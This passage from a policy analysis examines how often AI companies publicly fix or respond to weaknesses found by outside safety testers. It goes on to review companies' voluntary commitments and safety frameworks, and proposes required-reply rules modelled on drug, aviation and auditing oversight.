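| Significant risks without one | 154 | 86% of significant risks |
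| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

For a response to count, the company had to take a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the step publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside testing.

OpenAI's 2025 account of the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent meets this definition because it credits CAISI and describes a repair within one business day. A statement in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* would not be enough on its own. It says that outside assessors reviewed the methods and evidence behind some large experiments and pointed out gaps, which "were addressed". The repairs may have been excellent, but the statement doesn't say what OpenAI changed. A company that retrained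 a filter after a tester's email but told nobody would not meet the definition either.

Policymakers used 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. This count excludes government action on unpublished findings. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models may be an example, since they apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way to bypass the safeguards.

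The 86% figure also combines findings from testers who work in very different ways. UK AISI may spend months with a company's engineers before it publishes anything, while a university group may test a product it has bought and post the results online. A company is more likely to notice UK AISI's findings and has more reason to believe them. The 86% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of government findings that companies leave without a public response.

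### Fixes that leave no public trace

The study measured public evidence, which is different from what companies did. Suppose that companies properly fixed a share f of the 179 significant risks, and that a share p of those fixes left a public record good enough to count. Then:

f × p = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

| Share of fixes that left a good public record (p) | Share of significant risks that companies fixed (f) |
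|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The same count could therefore come from companies that ignored six findings in seven, or from companies that fixed everything and rarely mentioned it. The second extreme is hard to believe, because these hazards were already public and a company that had removed one would usually gain by saying so. Customers might otherwise assume it was still there. But a company may also keep quiet because a lawyer may see a description of the repair as an admission of fault, or because an attacker may use it against older versions that customers still run. The true share of findings that were fixed is probably well above 14% and well below 100%, and the study's data don't support a narrower estimate.

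The choice of reports may also make companies look worse than they are. Safety institutes tell a company about a weakness first and publish only some of their results. If the company fixes the weakness within a week and the institute never mentions it publicly, the study leaves out a good response. Companies also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

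However, a documented fix may not work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI said it had dealt with. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing safeguards) that would help with hacking, but UK AISI could not properly test that version. In the summer of 2025, by contrast, the institute had repeatedly attacked OpenAI's repaired biological safeguards, so it could judge them without relying on the company's word.

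### Data that would settle the question

The most useful record would show when the tester reported each finding, when the company replied, what the company changed, and whether the tester confirmed the repair. Institutes already know much of this and could publish totals without describing any weakness. For example, an institute could say that it reported 40 weaknesses in a year, that companies said they had fixed 31, and that retests confirmed 27 of those fixes.

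Researchers could also repeat the old attacks on current models. If 80% of the reported weaknesses had disappeared, companies might have acted on the reports, or the weaknesses might have disappeared by chance as newer models replaced older ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers could look for unreported weaknesses in archived versions of the old models and check whether current models still have them. Companies could not have fixed these in response to a report, so if 50% of them had also disappeared, the reports would account for roughly 30 of the 80 percentage points. The comparison would be fair only if the two sets of weaknesses were equally serious and equally hard to fix.

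Someone with access to a company's internal records could check more directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. An embedded evaluator could take a random sample of the 154 findings without a public response and check the companies' files for repairs. If the evaluator found proper repairs for 60% of the sample, companies would have fixed an estimated 117 of the 179 risks, or roughly two-thirds.

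### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

Missing evidence also makes it harder to tell whether companies kept their commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies (the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024). They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 answers and at first agreed on 363. They discussed the rest with their colleagues and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

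The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Results on sharing information varied widely, depending on what the companies had to show:

| Question | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Does the company belong to a forum or use another mechanism for sharing information? | 16 of 16 |
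| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
| Does the forum or mechanism share information on risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Does it share information with governments? | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies met the easiest test by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues counted a company as sharing with governments only if it gave the government information that was not already public, and they found no evidence that members used the consortium to do this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met that standard, because their 2024 memoranda gave the institute direct access to their models.

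By that standard, Google and Microsoft would probably qualify today, since they reached testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. That would make four of the 16. Some of the others do not build frontier models and may have little to share. But an agreement only shows that a company has a way to share information and hear about problems, so a company could get full marks on this question and still ignore everything the testers told it.

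Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish any. They also had a good reason not to disclose everything they do to protect model weights, an area where the average score was only 17%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments include a way to check them, such as a public report after six months on what each company has done. The September 2026 accord with the White House does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so outsiders may also struggle to tell whether companies keep those promises.

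### What companies promise to tell governments

In a safety framework, a company states what it will do about dangerous models, including whether it will tell a government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores were low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding. Even a company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

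The next table shows how five companies described sharing information with governments and others in the industry, and how Stelling and colleagues scored them.

| Company | What its framework said | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than the company's ASL-2 level of protection | 90% |
| G42, an Emirati company | It will share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the UAE government | 90% |
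| Amazon | It takes part in "threat sharing with other providers and government agencies" | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | It aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses a material risk to public safety | 50% |
| OpenAI | It works with government and industry bodies, but does not specify what it would share | 10% |

Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, so G42's score warrants some caution. Most of the 12 companies scored 25% or less.

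Small changes in wording can remove a promise altogether. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, the wording was "we may notify", which would let xAI stay silent every time and still follow its framework.

Companies may share more or less than they promise. OpenAI scored 10% here for its promises, but in 2025 its staff met UK AISI about once a week to discuss weaknesses in its safeguards. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

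None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The Belfer count of 1,120 leaves out any adverse finding that a company stops a tester from publishing. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' own reports on their models often leave out details of outside testing.

### What has changed since

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all updated their frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers concluded the first four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called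 "moving the goalposts". A pledge to pause is the strongest promise a company can make about how it will respond to a bad finding, so weakening it gives testers less reason to expect that a serious warning will delay a model.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the world could become less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

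The policy also adds risk reports, which Anthropic aims to have outsiders review, as METR did in October. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection. This would help governments prepare, but only for one kind of danger.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it will not follow. It describes the new reports as valuable for transparency but says they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything comparable in return.

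On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. It said the older framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Under the new one, staff investigate each safety incident, look for its root cause and check whether any law requires a report. If one does, they report to the "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". This is firmer than the vague language that scored 10%, but it adds little for an event that no law covers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials said OpenAI did not have to report. The section on incidents also sets no deadline for repairs.

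Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, so a company has a reason to put modest promises in the legal document and ambitious ones elsewhere. The promises that would give governments the most information may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

### What follows a bad finding in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal rules for access, responses, repairs, checks and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. The table gives three American examples of such rules.

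| Industry | Who reports the problem | Required or expected reply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), after inspecting a factory | A warning letter normally asks for a written reply within 15 working days | The FDA checks the repairs, often by inspecting again, before it closes the case. It can also ask a court to stop production |
| Aviation | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), after investigating a crash | The transportation secretary must answer a recommendation in writing within 90 days | The secretary must give a timetable for adopting the recommendation, or reasons for refusing. The public can read the answer |
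| Auditing | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after inspecting an audit firm | The firm has 12 months to fix defects in its quality control | If the firm does not satisfy the board in time, the board can publish its criticism |

The aviation rule would suit a safety institute well because neither the institute nor the NTSB is a regulator. The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must by law respond to them. If AI companies had the same duty, there would be a reply on file for each of the 179 significant risks. Researchers could then count how many risks companies had fixed and how many they had refused to fix, without having to guess what a missing reply meant.

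The auditing rule lets a firm keep criticism private if it fixes its defects in time, which addresses the concern that a public reply could help attackers. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an institute tells an AI company about a serious weakness in a filter. The company might have to reply by 22 March and finish the repair by 30 May. If the filter then passed the institute's retest, the institute would add the case to its yearly totals. If it failed, the institute would announce that the company had left a serious weakness open, without explaining how to exploit it.

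A year would be too long for AI, because a company may have replaced the model by then. The new model can have the same fault, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies update their systems without giving outside testers renewed access. A retest should therefore cover whichever model is on sale and any the company uses internally.

CAISI and UK AISI need companies' consent to test their models, whereas drug inspectors have a legal right to enter a factory. A company that faced deadlines and public criticism after every bad test might stop offering its models. Governments could avoid this by giving testers a right of access when they introduce the duty to reply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing as industries where assessors already work on site. If testing remains voluntary, a duty to reply in confidence is less likely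 to drive companies away than a duty to publish every answer.
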